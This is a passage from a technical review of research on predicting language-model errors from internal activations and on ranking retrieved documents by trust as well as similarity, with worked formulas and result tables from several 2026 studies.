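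On three tests of general knowledge, the direction scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the model's output across all 36 combinations of model and test. With 200 labelled questions, it still trailed by 8.2 to 12.8 points. The direction did beat a different way of reading the output, which scores the wording of each answer without letters, in 34 of the 36 combinations. A study that used only this weaker comparison could therefore have concluded that the models contained knowledge missing from their output.

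On TruthfulQA, however, the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. This may help explain why inference-time intervention worked so well, since Li and colleagues tested it on the only one of the four benchmarks where the activations improved on the output. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match the truth signal. If so, we shouldn't expect current models to gain nearly as much from the intervention as Alpaca did.

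Other recent studies find that activations add little. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error detector that already used the model's output. The detector's score, on which 1 is perfect, rose by at most 0.004 on one task and by 0.029 to 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations improved predictions of correctness by about three points or less over predictions based on facts about the question, such as its category. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible answer did at least as well as the probes.

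Much of what a correctness probe detects may simply be that a question is hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, found that on standard tests a probe on another model's activations predicts a model's errors about as well as a probe on its own. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared three predictors of whether a model would fail:

| Predictor | Score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
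| Probe on the model's activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| How often five other models failed on the question | 0.86–0.93 |

This objection is serious if we want to show that the model has private knowledge of its own errors. It matters less for a gate, which only has to withhold wrong answers. Running five other models takes a lot of compute, while a probe needs a single pass through one model.

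A probe is also useful before the model has written an answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that probes used at that point separated questions a model knew from questions it failed on all eight attempts, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95 on three models. Question length and subject popularity scored no more than 0.60 as predictors, so the probes weren't relying on either. The test left out the questions in between, which would be the hardest for a gate to sort.

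There is also some evidence of hidden knowledge, meaning information inside the model that its answers don't reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a puzzle in which an ant moves across a grid and the model has to judge a claim about where it ends up. On short paths, a probe of the model's internal state scored 0.70, while the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to track, both were close to chance.

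Some errors may be undetectable by any such gate. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether what it recalls is true. They found one class of false answers whose activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers. A popular myth could plausibly belong to this class, because a model trained on thousands of repetitions of it may recall it as easily as a fact.

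A gate may also fail when the task changes. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) improved error detection by reading the activations at the exact words of the answer. However, their detectors transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, so a gate trained on trivia may not work on medical advice.

### Weighting documents before the model reads them

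Search systems normally choose documents by their similarity to the question, so a joke about eating rocks is an excellent match for a question about eating rocks. Reliability-aware ranking adds a second number for how far to trust each document. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine the two as

r = ατ + (1 − α)s

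where τ is the document's trust score, s is its similarity to the question, and α sets the balance between them. The system gives the model the documents with the highest r. It computes τ outside the language model, so it also works with commercial models whose activations are secret.

Suppose that a satirical page has a trust score of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9, and a serious report has 0.9 and 0.7. At α = 0.5, the scores are

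- satirical page: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50
- report: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80

so the report wins. The two tie when 0.9 − 0.8α = 0.7 + 0.2α, which gives α = 0.2, and below that the satirical page wins. In Li and Chen's experiments, α = 0.6 worked best, and results were stable between 0.5 and 0.8.

The difficult part is finding τ. Li and Chen link documents that support or contradict each other, as judged by a small language model, and documents from the same source. They then choose the trust scores that minimise the total of three kinds of penalty:

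- (τ₁ − τ₂)² for two documents that are from the same source or support each other
- (τ₁ + τ₂ − 1)² for two documents that contradict each other
- (τ − y)² for a document that users have rated, where y is near 1 if they found it reliable and near 0 if they didn't

If the report and the satirical page contradict each other, the second penalty is zero whether their scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The links show only that the two pages disagree, so deciding which one to trust requires user feedback. Feedback on one document then spreads to others through the links.

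Li and Chen tested the method on 300 questions from each of three datasets, and added invented documents with false answers for half the questions. They simulated user feedback on 30% of the documents. With GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets, the results were:

| Ranking | Factual documents among the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 51% | 31% |
| Feedback without spreading | 62% | 36% |
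| Feedback spread through agreement and contradiction | 79% | 44% |
| The same, with links between documents from one source | 92% | 49% |

The third row is the fairest estimate because the source links in these two datasets are far more informative than they would be on the web. The datasets don't record where their documents came from, so the researchers invented sources and put factual and false documents in separate ones, which made every source either completely reliable or completely unreliable. The third row's advantage over the second is still good evidence that spreading feedback helps. Stronger models also benefited. With the full method, GPT-5 gained an average of 23 points across the three datasets.

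This ranking would have failed on the rock advice for two reasons. First, if the joke is the only page that answers the question, it ranks first whatever α is, and Google blamed this kind of gap. To avoid this, the system would also need a minimum trust score, below which it gives no answer. Second, the joke was on ResFrac's site. If the page inherited a trust score of 0.8 from the company, its r at α = 0.5 would be 0.85, and it would rank above the serious report.

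Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, come closer to using genre. They multiply each document's similarity score by a hand-set weight for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Satire has no weight of its own. On ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%.

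That figure is a poor measure of trustworthiness, because any document on the right topic counted as relevant. The share of deliberately misleading documents among the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. Misleading documents falsely labelled as a more reliable type were harder to suppress.

An internal signal can also filter documents, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses a linear probe to filter the retrieved text. Filtering lowered accuracy in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, in the worst case from 69.4% to 33.8%.

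Another option is to ask a model to rate the documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim in an answer against every retrieved document, tells the model where the documents conflict, and has it answer again. This raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 82.60% to 85.03%. Adding a model's ratings of how trustworthy each document was raised accuracy to 85.19%. TruthfulQA has about 800 questions, so the ratings added roughly one correct answer.

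In one of their failures, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. It then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing gum was illegal. Better ratings would have to prevent this kind of error.

A system could include genre in the ranking through τ by running a probe for satire on each page and lowering the page's trust score when the probe detects it. This wouldn't change the activations of the model that writes the answer. Ionescu and Chifu's results make this plausible, since their linear classifier recognised satire from a French site that wasn't in its training data. Such a probe might have caught the rock article even on ResFrac's site, because it classifies the text and doesn't use the publisher's name. It wouldn't catch the chewing-gum documents, because they were wrong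 but not satirical.
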